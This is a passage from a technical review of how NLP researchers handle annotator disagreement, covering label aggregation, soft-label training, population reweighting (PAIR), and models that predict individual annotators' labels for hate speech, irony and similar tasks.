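The result comes from only two datasets, and the original projects may have marked some genuine annotators as spammers, but it fits the arithmetic above. Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining these scores with other evidence, such as how long people spent on the task or whether they correctly answered unambiguous questions. T1 would presumably pass such a question, while the worker who always clicks "not hateful" would fail if the right answer were "hateful".

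### Where a single label is reasonable

These objections matter little when the correct answer can be checked. If a volunteer labels a plantation as forest for a land-cover map, the label is a mistake rather than a perspective to preserve. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* recommends weak methods for factual tasks, such as recording whether a bill passed, and warns that a strong approach to these tasks may treat noise as a viewpoint.

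A model like Dawid and Skene's can also produce usable labels from data that would be rejected on agreement scores alone. Passonneau and Carpenter asked crowd workers which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, collecting up to 25 labels per sentence. For most sentences, the model gave one sense a very high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. Those probabilities depend on the assumption that each word has one correct sense in its sentence.

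Aggregating is also reasonable when annotators apply one stated policy, as in prescriptive annotation, since users are entitled to the same rule for everyone. The majority may misread the policy, so the best check is a set of posts labelled by the people who wrote it. If the policy is unfair to the targeted group, the team should change it rather than try to fix it indirectly by keeping the annotators' labels separate.

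A more practical reason is that many annotators, including some on MultiDomain Agreement, label too few items for anyone to model them individually. But reliability weights are also hard to estimate from so few labels. Xu and Jurgens note that models with a hidden true label can perform poorly when labels are sparse. With the smoothing used above, a worker who labelled one tweet and disagreed with the majority would have an accuracy of 1/3 and a weight of −ln 2, so their vote would count for the opposite answer. Partial pooling can reduce this problem by pulling each annotator's estimate towards the group average. For workers with one or two labels, a plain vote is probably safer than an elaborate weighting.

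### NUTMEG: one answer per group

All these methods look for one answer per item. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, keep the idea of correcting for careless annotators but let each subpopulation have its own answer. They build on MACE, a 2013 model and one of the filters in the spam experiment. MACE assumes that an annotator either gives the item's true label or ignores the item and answers from habit. NUTMEG replaces the item's true label with the true label for the annotator's group. The probability that annotator j, from group g, gives item i the label a is then

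θ<sub>j</sub> · [a = T<sub>ig</sub>] + (1 − θ<sub>j</sub>) · ξ<sub>j</sub>(a)

where T<sub>ig</sub> is the group's hidden true label for the item, and the square bracket equals 1 if a matches it and 0 otherwise. θ<sub>j</sub> is the annotator's competence, the probability of answering in earnest, and ξ<sub>j</sub>(a) is the probability of choosing a when answering from habit. Note that θ here is a single number per person, unlike the error rates in Dawid and Skene's model. The researchers supply the groups, and the algorithm estimates everything else from the labels.

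On post 2, NUTMEG can infer "hateful" for the targeted group and "not hateful" for the outsiders without rating any annotator as less reliable. On post 3, where T1 and T2 disagree, it has to treat one of them as answering from habit.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, with 150 annotators, a minority group of 20%, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups. Its competence estimates also correlated more strongly with the annotators' true competence (0.81, against 0.58 for MACE). The simulation gave every group exactly one true answer per item, so it is a fair test of whether the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but real groups fit those assumptions less neatly.

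Small groups need many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item weren't enough to reach that level. With five randomly chosen annotators, nearly 60% of items would have no label from a minority that small. The groups disagreed on only a fifth of the items in this test, so assuming that the minority always agreed with the majority would have been 80% accurate, which makes the 92% less impressive.

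Ivey and colleagues then trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, and compared each group's predicted distribution of labels with the labels of new annotators from that group. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than majority voting, MACE or training on every annotator's labels separately. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think this is because the demographic groups didn't disagree systematically about what was offensive. They also removed groups that had supplied 5% or less of the labels, to make sure the remaining groups had enough data, so NUTMEG produced no separate labels for the smallest groups.

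NUTMEG falls between weak and strong perspectivism. It keeps T1's view of post 2 separate from O1's, which no single label can do. But it aggregates within each group, so how much it preserves depends on which groups the researchers choose. If they divided the five annotators by age instead, and T1 and T2 were each grouped with outsiders, NUTMEG could label post 2 "not hateful" for every group.

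## Training on the distribution of labels

NUTMEG still reduces each group's labels to one answer before developers train a classifier. To avoid choosing an answer, developers can train on every label or on the share of annotators who gave each label. Both methods work with ordinary classifiers and need no annotator IDs.

### Repeated items and soft labels

The simplest method is to copy each item once for every label it received. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, trace it to a 2008 paper by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis. Each copy adds −log q<sub>k</sub> to the loss, where k is the category its annotator chose and q<sub>k</sub> is the probability the model gives that category.

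In soft-label training, the item appears only once, with its soft label as the target. Writing p<sub>k</sub> for the share of annotators who chose category k, the cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log q<sub>k</sub>

Now suppose that n annotators labelled the item and n<sub>k</sub> of them chose category k, so that p<sub>k</sub> = n<sub>k</sub>/n. Adding up the losses of the n copies and grouping them by category gives

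−Σ<sub>j</sub> log q(y<sub>j</sub>) = −Σ<sub>k</sub> n<sub>k</sub> log q<sub>k</sub> = −n Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log q<sub>k</sub> = n H(p, q)

where y<sub>j</sub> is the label from annotator j. The repeated labels cost exactly n times as much as the soft label, so the same prediction minimises both. For post 2 that prediction is 40%.

The factor n only affects how much each item counts, so a post with ten labels has twice the influence of a post with five. Every tweet in HS-Brexit has six labels, so the choice of method doesn't change the balance between tweets, but some messages in ConvAbuse have more labels than others. Developers who want every item to count equally can divide each copy's loss by n.

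### Same target, different route

The derivation shows where training should end up, but not whether it gets there. With repeated labels, the model is trained on T1's "hateful" at one step and O1's "not hateful" at another, which pull the prediction in opposite directions. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, studied a similar method that uses each item once per pass through the data, with a label drawn at random from those the item received. They prove that the expected loss equals the soft-label loss. The random draws add noise, which for two categories is proportional to p(1 − p). The value of p(1 − p) is 0.24 for posts 2 and 3 and zero for posts 1 and 4, where everyone agreed.

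They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. When they used all the labels, the random draws and the soft labels did equally well. When they simulated having only five labels per photograph, the random draws did slightly better, with a cross-entropy of 0.560 against the full set of human labels, compared with 0.586 for soft labels. A soft label based on five votes is a rough estimate, and a model trained on the same estimate in every pass may fit its errors too closely. Most hate speech datasets have about five labels per item, but the experiment covers only photographs and five training runs per setting.

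Kurniawan and colleagues compared repeated items with soft labels on text datasets, including HS-Brexit, MultiDomain Agreement, ArMIS and ChaosNLI. The two usually did about equally well. Soft labels were better on ArMIS, while repetition was better on HS-Brexit and ChaosNLI with the larger of their models, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA. Training longer on the soft labels didn't close the gap. However, repetition takes more computation because it enlarges the training set, which became 100 times larger for ChaosNLI. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's other method avoids this enlargement by showing the model one of the item's actual labels on each pass and working through them in turn.

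### Other losses

Developers can also train on a divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the annotators' distribution. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log(p<sub>k</sub>/q<sub>k</sub>). It equals the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the labels, so training on either has the same effect. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) also tries squared error and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

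All these losses are lowest when the prediction matches the soft label. The choice between them matters when a model can't tell apart posts with different soft labels and has to give them the same prediction. Average cross-entropy is then lowest at the mean of their soft labels. Kurniawan and colleagues also tried a loss of 1 − Σ<sub>k</sub> min(p<sub>k</sub>, q<sub>k</sub>). For two categories, this is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual share, and its average is lowest at the median. On HS-Brexit, one model trained with this loss predicted zero for every test tweet. They attribute this to the imbalance between the categories, which would have this effect because the median is zero if most tweets have no "hateful" labels, however many annotators labelled the rest hateful.

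### What the model cannot know

The soft label is also the most a model can learn from repeated items if its only input is the text. T1's and O1's copies of post 2 contain the same words, so the model has to give both the same prediction, and the best it can do is match the average. Recording who gave each label makes no difference unless the model receives that information. Xu and Jurgens write p(y | x) for a model that predicts a distribution from the item x, and p(y | x, a) for one that also receives the annotator a.

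So even a perfect soft-label model predicts 40% for both post 2 and post 3, and can't say who objects to either.

A further problem with real models is that a prediction of 40% can mean either that annotators are divided or that the model can't predict their labels. Suppose a model can't distinguish between ten posts, four of which everyone finds hateful and six of which nobody does. Predicting 40% for all ten minimizes its cross-entropy loss, although no one disagrees about any of them. *Perspectives in Play* gives an example from ConvAbuse in which every annotator called a message abusive, but the best soft-label model predicted abuse with only 55% confidence.

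### Does this count as strong perspectivism?

Cabitza and colleagues count repeated items as strong perspectivism, so soft labels should count too. There are also practical reasons to count them. A majority vote treats post 2 like post 4, but a platform with a soft-label model could send any post it scores above 30% to a moderator, so T1's and T2's objections would have an effect. Soft labels also work for datasets like MultiDomain Agreement, where many workers labelled only a handful of tweets, and they let researchers withhold the IDs that could expose their annotators.

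The 2025 edition of the competition that Vitsakis and colleagues entered used the word "perspectivist" more narrowly. As Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, it had one task for predicting soft labels and a separate "perspectivist" task for predicting each annotator's labels. The narrower use is better, because a perspective has to belong to someone. The 30% threshold would also send post 3 to the moderator, and nothing would show that the two posts divide people differently.

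Calling soft labels "strong" is still defensible on the loose definition, provided nobody concludes that the model represents the targeted group.

### Origins in tagging and photographs

*A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) mainly tested whether annotators' disagreement could help a model find the gold labels. Representing people was not the original purpose of soft labels. The paper built on a 2019 study of CIFAR-10H by Peterson and colleagues and extended it to labelling words by part of speech and to another set of photographs. All three tasks had gold labels. Compared with training on the majority vote, soft labels raised accuracy from 77.9% to 80.0% on the words, from 80.4% to 84.9% on the new photographs and from 65.7% to 66.6% on CIFAR-10H.

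They also found that it matters how developers calculate a soft label. The obvious way is to divide each category's votes by the total. The alternative is a softmax, which raises e to the power of each count before dividing. A softmax gives some probability to categories that nobody chose, which helped on the two datasets with few labels per item, where the annotators had all missed the gold label on 11% of items. But it also shrinks minorities, as these examples with two categories show:

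| Votes for "hateful" | Share of votes | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 27% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 27% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | Almost 0% |

With two categories, the softmax depends only on the difference between the counts. So if 40% of annotators object, their share of the target falls as the number of annotators grows, until the soft label is practically a majority vote. That may be acceptable when the minority is probably mistaken, but it's a poor choice for preserving minority views.

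In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) used soft labels to supplement gold labels. Their model has two outputs, one trained on the gold label and the other on the soft label, and the training loss is the sum of the two outputs' losses. They scored only the gold-label output. On word labelling, adding the soft-label output raised accuracy from 85.7% to between 86.6% and 86.8%, depending on the loss. The gain could have come just from the extra annotators' knowledge, so they replaced the gold labels in training with the majority vote of those same annotators. Accuracy fell overall, but the model with two outputs was still ahead, by 76.0% to 75.2% at best. They think that soft labels keep a model from becoming overconfident on unclear items. By the stage-by-stage test, their method keeps disagreement in the training target but drops it from the answer they use.

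Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, ran a similar check on handwritten digits. New labels can correct old mistakes, so they compared soft labels with the majority vote of the same new annotators. On digits that people disagreed about, soft labels weighted by annotators' uncertainty raised accuracy by about one to four percentage points, depending on the network. They consider more realistic probabilities on difficult digits the larger benefit.

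### Hate speech, abuse, irony and stance

*Perspectives in Play* tested soft labels on four subjective tasks. The data were 27,665 posts from the social network Gab labelled for hate speech, the ConvAbuse messages, about 3,000 social media posts labelled for irony, and about 900 news search results labelled for their stance on a controversial topic. Most items had three to five labels. The researchers trained two language models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, on the soft labels. They compared these with a model trained on the majority vote and an "ensemble" that predicted each annotator's label and then took a vote.

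The results for RoBERTa are below. Distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the annotators' soft labels, and lower is better. F1 measures agreement with the majority label, averaged over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Task | Distance, ensemble | Distance, soft labels | F1, ensemble | F1, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.264 | 0.052 | 47.8 | 72.3 |
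| Abuse | 0.131 | 0.127 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Irony | 0.583 | 0.134 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Stance | 0.210 | 0.085 | 59.2 | 61.1 |

Soft labels beat the ensemble in every comparison, but on abuse detection the RoBERTa model trained on the majority vote had a higher F1 than the soft-label model. The researchers attribute the majority-vote model's higher score to higher agreement among ConvAbuse's annotators, which left less disagreement to learn from.

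The large gain on hate speech reflects a weak baseline more than a benefit of soft labels. The baseline ensemble was right on 91.49% of posts and had an F1 of 47.8, the same scores a program would get by answering "not hateful" every time. Its scores on abuse fit the same pattern. Developers would normally fix such a model before comparing it with another, for instance by giving the rare category more weight.

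Some of the baseline distances also can't be right. The BERT model trained on majority votes matched the majority label on about 91.5% of the Gab posts, yet its reported average distance is 0.694. When a prediction and a soft label favour the same one of two categories, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.31. Even if all the remaining posts had the maximum distance of 1, the average could only reach 0.37. Some software reports the square root of the divergence instead, but the average would still be at most 0.60. Soft-label models very likely come closer to the soft labels, since they are trained to match them, but these figures don't show how much closer.

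Two choices in preparing the data also limit what can be learned from the study about minority views among annotators. The researchers dropped every item without a majority label to compare all the models fairly, which removed the ties. They also calculated the soft labels with a softmax, which gave the label of one objector out of three a weight of 27% in the target instead of 33%.

Kurniawan and colleagues tested these methods more broadly, counting each combination of dataset, model and measure as one setting. Training on repeated items and training on soft labels both beat training on the majority vote in 68 of 78 settings. Most of the exceptions for soft labels were on measures that compare the model's top answer with the majority label, where a model trained on that label has a natural advantage.

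### Labels on a scale

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the labels. Suppose every annotator rates a reply 6 out of 6 for sarcasm. One model puts 90% of its probability on 5 and the rest on 6, and another puts 90% on 1 and the rest on 6. Both get the same cross-entropy, because it depends only on the probability each model assigns to the label the annotators chose.

DeMeVa, the Utrecht University team of Ignatev and colleagues, therefore tried losses that take order into account. One was the cumulative absolute distance,

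CAD(P, Q) = Σ<sub>n</sub> |F<sub>P</sub>(n) − F<sub>Q</sub>(n)|

where F<sub>P</sub>(n) is the share of annotators who chose label n or lower, and F<sub>Q</sub>(n) is the model's prediction of that share. In the example, the first model's distance is 0.9 and the second's is 4.5. A second loss replaced the absolute difference with a Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The team trained RoBERTa-base on two of the competition's datasets: 7,040 replies rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6, and 500 question pairs that four annotators rated from −5 to 5 as paraphrases. The competition scored both with the Wasserstein distance, which equals CAD on scales like these. On sarcasm, the CAD model scored 0.800 and the Jensen–Shannon model 0.831. Both were better than the most-frequent baseline's 1.169 and close to the 0.792 the team got by prompting a large language model. On paraphrases, the two models scored 1.59 and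 1.68, much better than the baseline's 3.23 but well behind the best prompting result of 1.12.

A third approach grouped question pairs with similar soft labels and trained the model to predict each pair's group along with its soft label. It scored 1.66. None of the reported models used plain cross-entropy alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether taking order into account helped.

Ignatev and colleagues suspect that the paraphrase data were too sparse. Four annotators can choose at most four of the scale's eleven points, so at least seven points get a soft label of zero, even if a fifth annotator might well have chosen one of them. A model that spreads its probability over neighbouring points may describe people's opinions better and still get a worse score. The test set also had only 50 pairs, so small differences between models are hard to trust.

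### Matching the annotators to a population

A soft label reflects the views of the people who labeled the item. If their views differ from those of the people the classifier is meant to serve, a model can reproduce the soft label perfectly and still be wrong about what those people think. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt a standard remedy from opinion surveys. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), repeats the labels of under-represented groups.

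Researchers first divide the annotators into groups and give everyone in group s the weight

w<sub>s</sub> = P<sub>s</sub> / S<sub>s</sub>

where P<sub>s</sub> is the group's share of the population and S<sub>s</sub> its share of the annotators. They multiply all the weights by a convenient constant, round them, and include each label that many times. Suppose six annotators of type A and three of type B label a tweet, but the population is half A and half B. The weights are 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75 for A and 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5 for B. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so every B label appears twice and the totals are equal. Because copying a label only multiplies its loss, developers could apply the weights directly to the loss and avoid the rounding.

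Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets with real labels. They simulated two types of annotator, one less likely and one more likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Models trained on too many annotators of the first type predicted the share of "offensive" labels less accurately, and the error grew with the gap between the types. PAIR reduced the error to about the level seen with a balanced set of annotators. F1 hardly changed, so a team that looked only at the top label would have missed the problem.

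For hate speech, which was much rarer, PAIR didn't help on the full set of tweets, but it did seem to help on the tweets that 40% to 60% of the original annotators had called hateful.

The simulation satisfies PAIR's main assumption by design, since the two types label differently and everyone within a type behaves alike. In a real project, researchers need to know which characteristics affect the labels, get honest answers about them from the annotators, and find reliable population figures. They also have to assume that the three B annotators they hired resemble the B people they didn't hire, because repeating three people's labels gives them more influence without adding new opinions.

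PAIR can also reduce the influence of the people perspectivists most want to hear. Suppose the group that the four posts target makes up 10% of the population. T1 and T2 are 40% of the annotators, so each gets a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, while each outsider gets 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The soft label falls from 40% to 10% for post 2, but only to 35% for post 3. The two labels now differ, but the post that both targeted annotators find hateful has a much lower one than the post that divides them. If the two groups had equal weight instead, post 2 would rise to 50% and post 3 to about 42%. The formula doesn't determine which population is the right one for judging an insult, so the researchers have to decide that before they calculate any weights.

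## Training a model to predict each annotator

PAIR changes how much each annotator counts towards a soft label, but a model trained that way still makes one prediction per post. To predict "hateful" for T1 and "not hateful" for O1, the model has to distinguish between the two annotators. Researchers have tried giving each annotator an output layer, a learned vector or a small set of extra weights. They have also given language models some of an annotator's earlier labels as input.

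When these methods involve training, the loss is usually a sum over the labels that exist. Xu and Jurgens write it in roughly this form:

L = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j∈A(i)</sub> ℓ(y<sub>ij</sub>, p<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>))

Here A(i) is the set of annotators who labelled item i, y<sub>ij</sub> is the label annotator j gave it, p<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) is the model's prediction for that annotator, and ℓ is typically cross-entropy. Missing labels need no special treatment because they aren't in the sum. If O2 had skipped post 2, the model would still predict O2's label for it, but that prediction wouldn't affect the loss.

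### An output layer for each annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) presents the best-known design. BERT-base, a pretrained language model, turns each post into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator has an output layer that multiplies those numbers by its own weights and converts the result into a probability for each label. Training on post 2 adjusts T1's layer to fit T1's label and O1's layer to fit O1's, so the two labels no longer pull a single output in opposite directions. Both labels also adjust BERT, so it learns from every annotator.

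Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues call this the multi-task model. They compared it with an ensemble that has a separate copy of BERT for each annotator, a multi-label model that has one layer with an output for each annotator, and a baseline, which was an ordinary classifier trained on the majority vote. For yes-or-no labels, the multi-task and multi-label models can represent the same predictions if each annotator's layer is linear, because a softmax over two categories depends only on the difference between their scores, which a single output can represent. Any gap between the two models' results would therefore come from how they train.

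The hate speech data were the Gab posts that *Perspectives in Play* also used, with 86,529 labels from 18 annotators. Annotators labelled 4,807 posts each on average, but the number varied a lot, and a table with a row for every post and a column for every annotator would be 83% empty. The other dataset, GoEmotions, contains Reddit posts labelled for emotions. The researchers treated six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) as separate yes-or-no tasks, which, with hate speech, made seven tasks.

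There is reason to expect a model that predicts each annotator separately to be more accurate than one trained on majority votes. Suppose two posts contain the same insult, but different people labelled them. If most of the first post's annotators find the insult offensive and most of the second's don't, the majority vote gives the posts opposite labels, even if every annotator was perfectly consistent. Training a separate output on each annotator's labels removes this contradiction.

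The multi-task model matched or beat the majority-vote baseline on all seven tasks. But the researchers scored it by comparing the majority of its predictions for all the annotators with the majority of the real labels. That test can count a correct set of predictions as an error. Suppose seven of the 18 Gab annotators would call a post hateful and the other eleven would not. A model that predicted every annotator correctly would give "not hateful" as the majority label. But only about three people labelled each post. If those three were chosen at random, at least two of them would come from the seven about a third of the time, and the gold label would be "hateful".

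The researchers also used the separate outputs to estimate how much annotators would disagree about a post. On all seven tasks, the variation among the predicted labels tracked the annotators' actual disagreement better than traditional estimates of a model's uncertainty did. This helps with the ambiguity of a soft-label prediction of 40%. If two of five outputs give a probability near 100% that a post is hateful and three give one near 0%, the annotators are likely to disagree, whereas if all five give 40%, each annotator's label is uncertain.

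For a yes-or-no task, each extra annotator adds 769 weights if their layer has one output, or 1,538 if it has two, compared with about 110 million in BERT-base. Data is the bigger problem, because someone who has labelled ten posts supplies only ten examples for setting hundreds of weights. The model also can't predict a new annotator's labels until that person has labelled some posts and the developers have trained a layer on them.

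### A vector for each annotator

Developers can instead share the output layer and describe each annotator with a learned vector, often called an embedding. Mokhberian and colleagues did this in 2024 with a model called Annotator-Aware Representations for Texts (AART). As Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio explain in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025), AART adds the annotator's vector to the vector for the text:

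g(x<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) = e(x<sub>i</sub>) + f(a<sub>j</sub>)

The shared output layer then predicts a label from the sum. AART's loss has three parts. The first is cross-entropy on the individual labels. The second penalises large annotator vectors, which keeps the vectors of people with few labels close to the average. The third is a contrastive loss meant to bring the vectors of similar annotators together.

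Simple addition can be too restrictive, because if the shared layer is linear, an annotator's vector adds the same amount to their score for "hateful" on every post. Such a model can learn that T1 uses the label more readily than O1, but it can't fit the table of four posts. On post 2, T2 says "hateful" and O3 doesn't, so T2's fixed amount must be larger than O3's. Their labels are reversed on post 3, which would require O3's amount to be larger. A shared layer with a hidden step between input and output can avoid this problem by letting the effect of the annotator's vector depend on the text.

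Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, make that dependence explicit. Their model uses two vectors, one for the annotator and one for the annotator's labelling tendencies:

E = E<sub>text</sub> + α<sub>n</sub>E<sub>n</sub> + α<sub>a</sub>E<sub>a</sub>

E<sub>a</sub> is the annotator's vector, and E<sub>n</sub> is the vector for their labelling tendencies. The model calculates the weights α<sub>n</sub> and α<sub>a</sub> from both the sentence and the annotator, so the influence of a person's vector can vary widely from post to post.

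AART learns a vector for each annotator that is as long as the text vector, usually 768 numbers. This is no smaller than a separate output layer for a yes-or-no task. But an output layer needs another set of weights for every added label, so the vector is smaller on an eleven-point scale. The model still can't learn a vector for a new annotator without some of that person's labels.

### Strictness or a different reading

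*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, June 2026) reports an experiment that provides evidence on how much annotators differ in ways other than how readily they use each label. The experiment used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral foundations: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and purity. For each foundation, the label records whether the tweet expresses its virtue, its vice (harm, in the case of care) or neither.

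They compared three versions of BERT. The baseline makes the same prediction for everyone. The bias-only version adds three numbers per annotator, one for each label, which is the fixed adjustment that can't fit T2 and O3. The linear version gives each annotator a separate output layer with 771 weights. All the figures are F1 scores on individual annotators' labels, averaged over the three categories.

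| Version | Weights per annotator | Fairness | Purity | All five foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator information | 0 | 69.7 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
| Bias only | 3 | 71.1 | 62.7 | 66.8 |
| Separate linear layer | 771 | 74.9 | 72.9 | 72.8 |

Adding only 69 learned numbers, three for each of 23 annotators, raised the average score by 4.2 points. Ren and colleagues got a similar score when they replaced these numbers with each annotator's label frequencies divided by the overall frequencies. They argue that the learned numbers still contain extra information, because their sizes differ from the frequencies. But if that information doesn't improve the predictions, there is little reason to think it describes the annotators better.

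A general tendency to see vice or virtue in any tweet can't explain the further six points from the linear version, which suggests that annotators respond differently to particular content. Another possible explanation is that a separate layer partly learns the habits of the team that handled a topic, since some groups of annotators had never labelled the same tweets.

When the researchers switched on all 23 outputs for every tweet and averaged them, the linear version did much worse at predicting the aggregated label than a model trained on aggregated labels. They take this as evidence that a good score on aggregated labels can hide differences between individuals. The result also raises doubts about the individual predictions, because many of the 23 outputs were predicting the labels of people who had never labelled tweets on that topic. A layer that predicts T1 well on posts about immigration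 may therefore be unreliable on other subjects, and the average score on familiar topics wouldn't reveal it.

### Generating the weights with a second network

Output layers and vectors change what happens after or around the text encoder. An adapter changes how the encoder itself processes the text. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers freeze a weight matrix W and add a correction made from two thin matrices:

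W′ = W + BA

A full 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries. If B has two columns and A has two rows, together they have only 3,072. Developers could train a separate set of these corrections for each annotator, but each set has about 660,000 weights across all the layers of RoBERTa-base, a model closely related to BERT.

Ignatev and colleagues avoid storing a separate set of adapters for each annotator by training a second network, called a hypernetwork. It takes an annotator's ID and a layer number, and produces the matrices A and B for that annotator and layer. RoBERTa stays frozen. The hypernetwork has 5.3 million trainable weights with six annotators and 5.9 million with 819, an increase of roughly 740 per added annotator. Storing 819 separate sets of adapters would take about 540 million weights, more than four times as many as RoBERTa has.

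They tested the method on a collection of English posts and replies labelled for irony, a set of tweets labelled for toxicity, and MultiDomain Agreement. They report 334 annotators for MultiDomain Agreement and 819 for the toxicity tweets, but MultiDomain Agreement had 819, so they have probably swapped the two totals. Annotator-level F1 is the average of each person's score, while pooled F1 counts every prediction equally, so people who labelled more have more influence on it.

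| Dataset | Measure | Majority-vote model | AART | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | Annotator-level F1 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| | Pooled F1 | 72.0 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Irony | Annotator-level F1 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 53.2 |
| | Pooled F1 | 60.2 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Toxicity | Annotator-level F1 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| | Pooled F1 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 76.2 |

The hypernetwork was competitive with AART overall, but on irony it did worse for the average annotator than a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. It also needs careful tuning, because with a higher learning rate or less dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), it often learned to predict only the most common label.

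Ignatev and colleagues emphasise that their method trains about 5.6 million weights, compared with AART's 124.9 million, but nearly all of that reduction comes from freezing RoBERTa. AART's annotator vectors account for only about 0.6 million weights, so for a single task the finished AART model is smaller than a frozen RoBERTa plus a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork method saves memory during training, and saves storage if several tasks share the same frozen model, but it was about sixteen times slower per training step.

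The hypernetwork identifies annotators only by their IDs, so it can't make predictions for anyone who isn't on its list. Another practical advantage of freezing the encoder is that, if it was already a working classifier, a platform could fall back on its general prediction for these users. Ignatev and colleagues suggest using demographic information or the perspective of the most similar known annotator, but they tested neither.

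### Showing a language model someone's earlier labels

A language model can predict an annotator's labels without having any weights specific to that annotator. The developer gives the model a prompt containing several items with the annotator's labels, then adds a new item and asks for its label. In this method, called in-context learning, the model learns a pattern from the examples while its weights stay the same.

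DeMeVa, Ignatev and colleagues' team in the 2025 competition, prompted three language models from 2024 with ten of an annotator's earlier labels at a time: GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The team chose the examples in two ways. Similarity-based sampling picks items that resemble the new one, with a penalty for items that resemble each other. Stratified sampling does not use the text. It picks examples so that each label appears about as often as the annotator normally uses it. If T1 calls a third of posts hateful, about three of the ten examples are posts T1 called hateful.

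Neither method was clearly better at predicting individuals. Similar examples helped with irony, which has only two labels, while stratified examples were slightly better for GPT-4o on the six-point sarcasm scale. The choice of model mattered more. On irony, Haiku and Llama made more errors than a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label, which DeMeVa attributes to their weaker performance in some of the dataset's nine languages.

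The team also checked whether the models were imitating particular people. One of the four paraphrase annotators used 0 far more often than the others, even for unrelated pairs of questions. The models tended to reproduce this pattern, and they never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. The models were worse at predicting disagreement about texts that seem straightforward. In one exchange, someone recalled the days of silver rupees and another person replied by asking how old they were. More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic, but the models often predicted unanimous agreement on exchanges like this.

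Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, combined prompting with training, and their system won that competition. They started with Gemma 3, an open language model from Google with 12 billion parameters, and trained it in two steps:

1. They trained it on more than 40 datasets that contain human variation or other kinds of uncertainty, all converted to the same format of a description followed by items and labels.
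2. They trained it on the competition dataset, with each training sequence containing only one annotator's labels.

In both steps, the loss is calculated only on the annotators' responses, not on the items. This trains the model to predict a person's next label from their earlier ones. To make a prediction, the developers fill a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) with randomly chosen examples and read off the probability of each permitted label. They submit the most probable label for yes-or-no tasks and the median for rating scales, since the median minimises the expected distance from the person's actual rating.

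In the table below, the irony and inference figures are error rates. The sarcasm and paraphrase figures are the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale's length. Lower is better for both.

| Task | Annotators | Most frequent label | GPT-4o, similar examples | GPT-4o, stratified examples | Opt-ICL | Opt-ICL, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
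| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.305 |
| Sarcasm | More than 800 | 0.238 | 0.175 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.119 | 0.216 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.270 | 0.321 |

On the six-point sarcasm scale, 0.156 means Opt-ICL missed by about 0.8 of a point on average. The improvement on irony is small, with the winning system getting 29% of individual labels wrong, compared with 32% for a program that always gives the same answer.

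Opt-ICL did worse on every task when it saw only one earlier label. On the paraphrase task, its error nearly doubled, even though the prompts included the annotator's ID and the model had seen all four annotators in training, so it could in principle have linked each ID to that annotator's habits. Removing demographic details made little difference. Training on the competition data helped on irony and sarcasm, which had tens of thousands of labels, but not on the two small datasets. On the inference task, the model without this training had a lower error rate, at 0.243, but with 50 test items the difference wasn't significant.

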